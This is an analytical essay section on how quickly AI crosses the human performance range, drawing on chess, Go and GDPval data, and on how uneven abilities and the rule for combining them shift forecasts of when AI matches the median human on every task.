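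### How fast does AI cross the human range?

On one view, the choice of comparison group hardly matters, because AI passes so quickly from typical to best human performance. Go is the usual example. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander writes that Go programs went from never having won a game against a professional to beating a world champion in six months. He argues that AI has often gone from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the gap between expert and genius is smaller than the gap between child and expert.

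The research group AI Impacts, where Grace worked on this question, measured from a lower point in the human range and found much slower crossings. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), and Go took over 30 years (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). StarCraft took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional. Image classification was the quickest of these, taking three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020). AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* adds that translation and driving also seem to be moving through the human range gradually, and that the clearest fast crossings are in easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

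The two views mostly concern different parts of the skill range. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best human player on record. If programs had improved at a steady rate over those 49 years, they would have gained about 42 points a year, taking 40 years to get from 800 to 2500, the rating a grandmaster needs, and nine more to reach 2882. Choosing a grandmaster rather than an ordinary adult as the benchmark would have moved a forecast by decades, and choosing the world champion rather than a grandmaster would have moved it much less.

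Current AI is improving faster than those game programs did. On OpenAI's GDPval tasks, the best model went from slightly below experienced professionals to well above them within a year. That supports the fast view for progress from typical to strong professional, at least for documents and spreadsheets. It doesn't show that progress is as fast in prize-level work, which Alexander points out has fewer human examples to train on.

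### The first system to pass every task

When an AI's abilities are uneven, a forecast of when it will match a typical human on every task depends on its weakest ability. By the time that ability reaches the human median, the others will be far above that median.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the example from the first section, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. If both scores had risen at the same rate until the puzzle score reached the average, the mathematics score would have been 3.01 standard deviations above average, better than about 99.9% of the comparison group. But developers work on weak spots, so the gap can narrow, as it did with Google's next model.

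The same reasoning works for more abilities. Suppose a system's abilities follow a bell curve around their average, with a spread of one human standard deviation. The weakest of ten abilities will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations below that average, so when the weakest reaches the human median, the average is at about the 94th percentile of people. With 1,000 abilities, the weakest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below, so the average is above the 99.9th percentile.

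This makes the combining rule at least as important as the comparison group. If all abilities improve together, requiring the weakest of ten abilities to reach the threshold, rather than their average, takes 1.5 standard deviations more progress. Raising the threshold from the median to the 90th percentile takes 1.3. Two people who both say "median human" but combine abilities differently can therefore disagree more about the date than two people who choose different percentiles.

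Alexander uses the same unevenness to argue that AI will take longer to reach the top of the human range. An AI may beat experts head to head because it is vastly better in some ways, even if it is still hopeless in others, but genius requires a large set of skills without such weaknesses.

The weaker Metaculus question already shows the effect. GPT-4 was credited with meeting the question's SAT criterion, and AI later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But by Mollick's count, nobody had yet shown a system exploring 24 rooms of a 1980s video game, which is another of the criteria.
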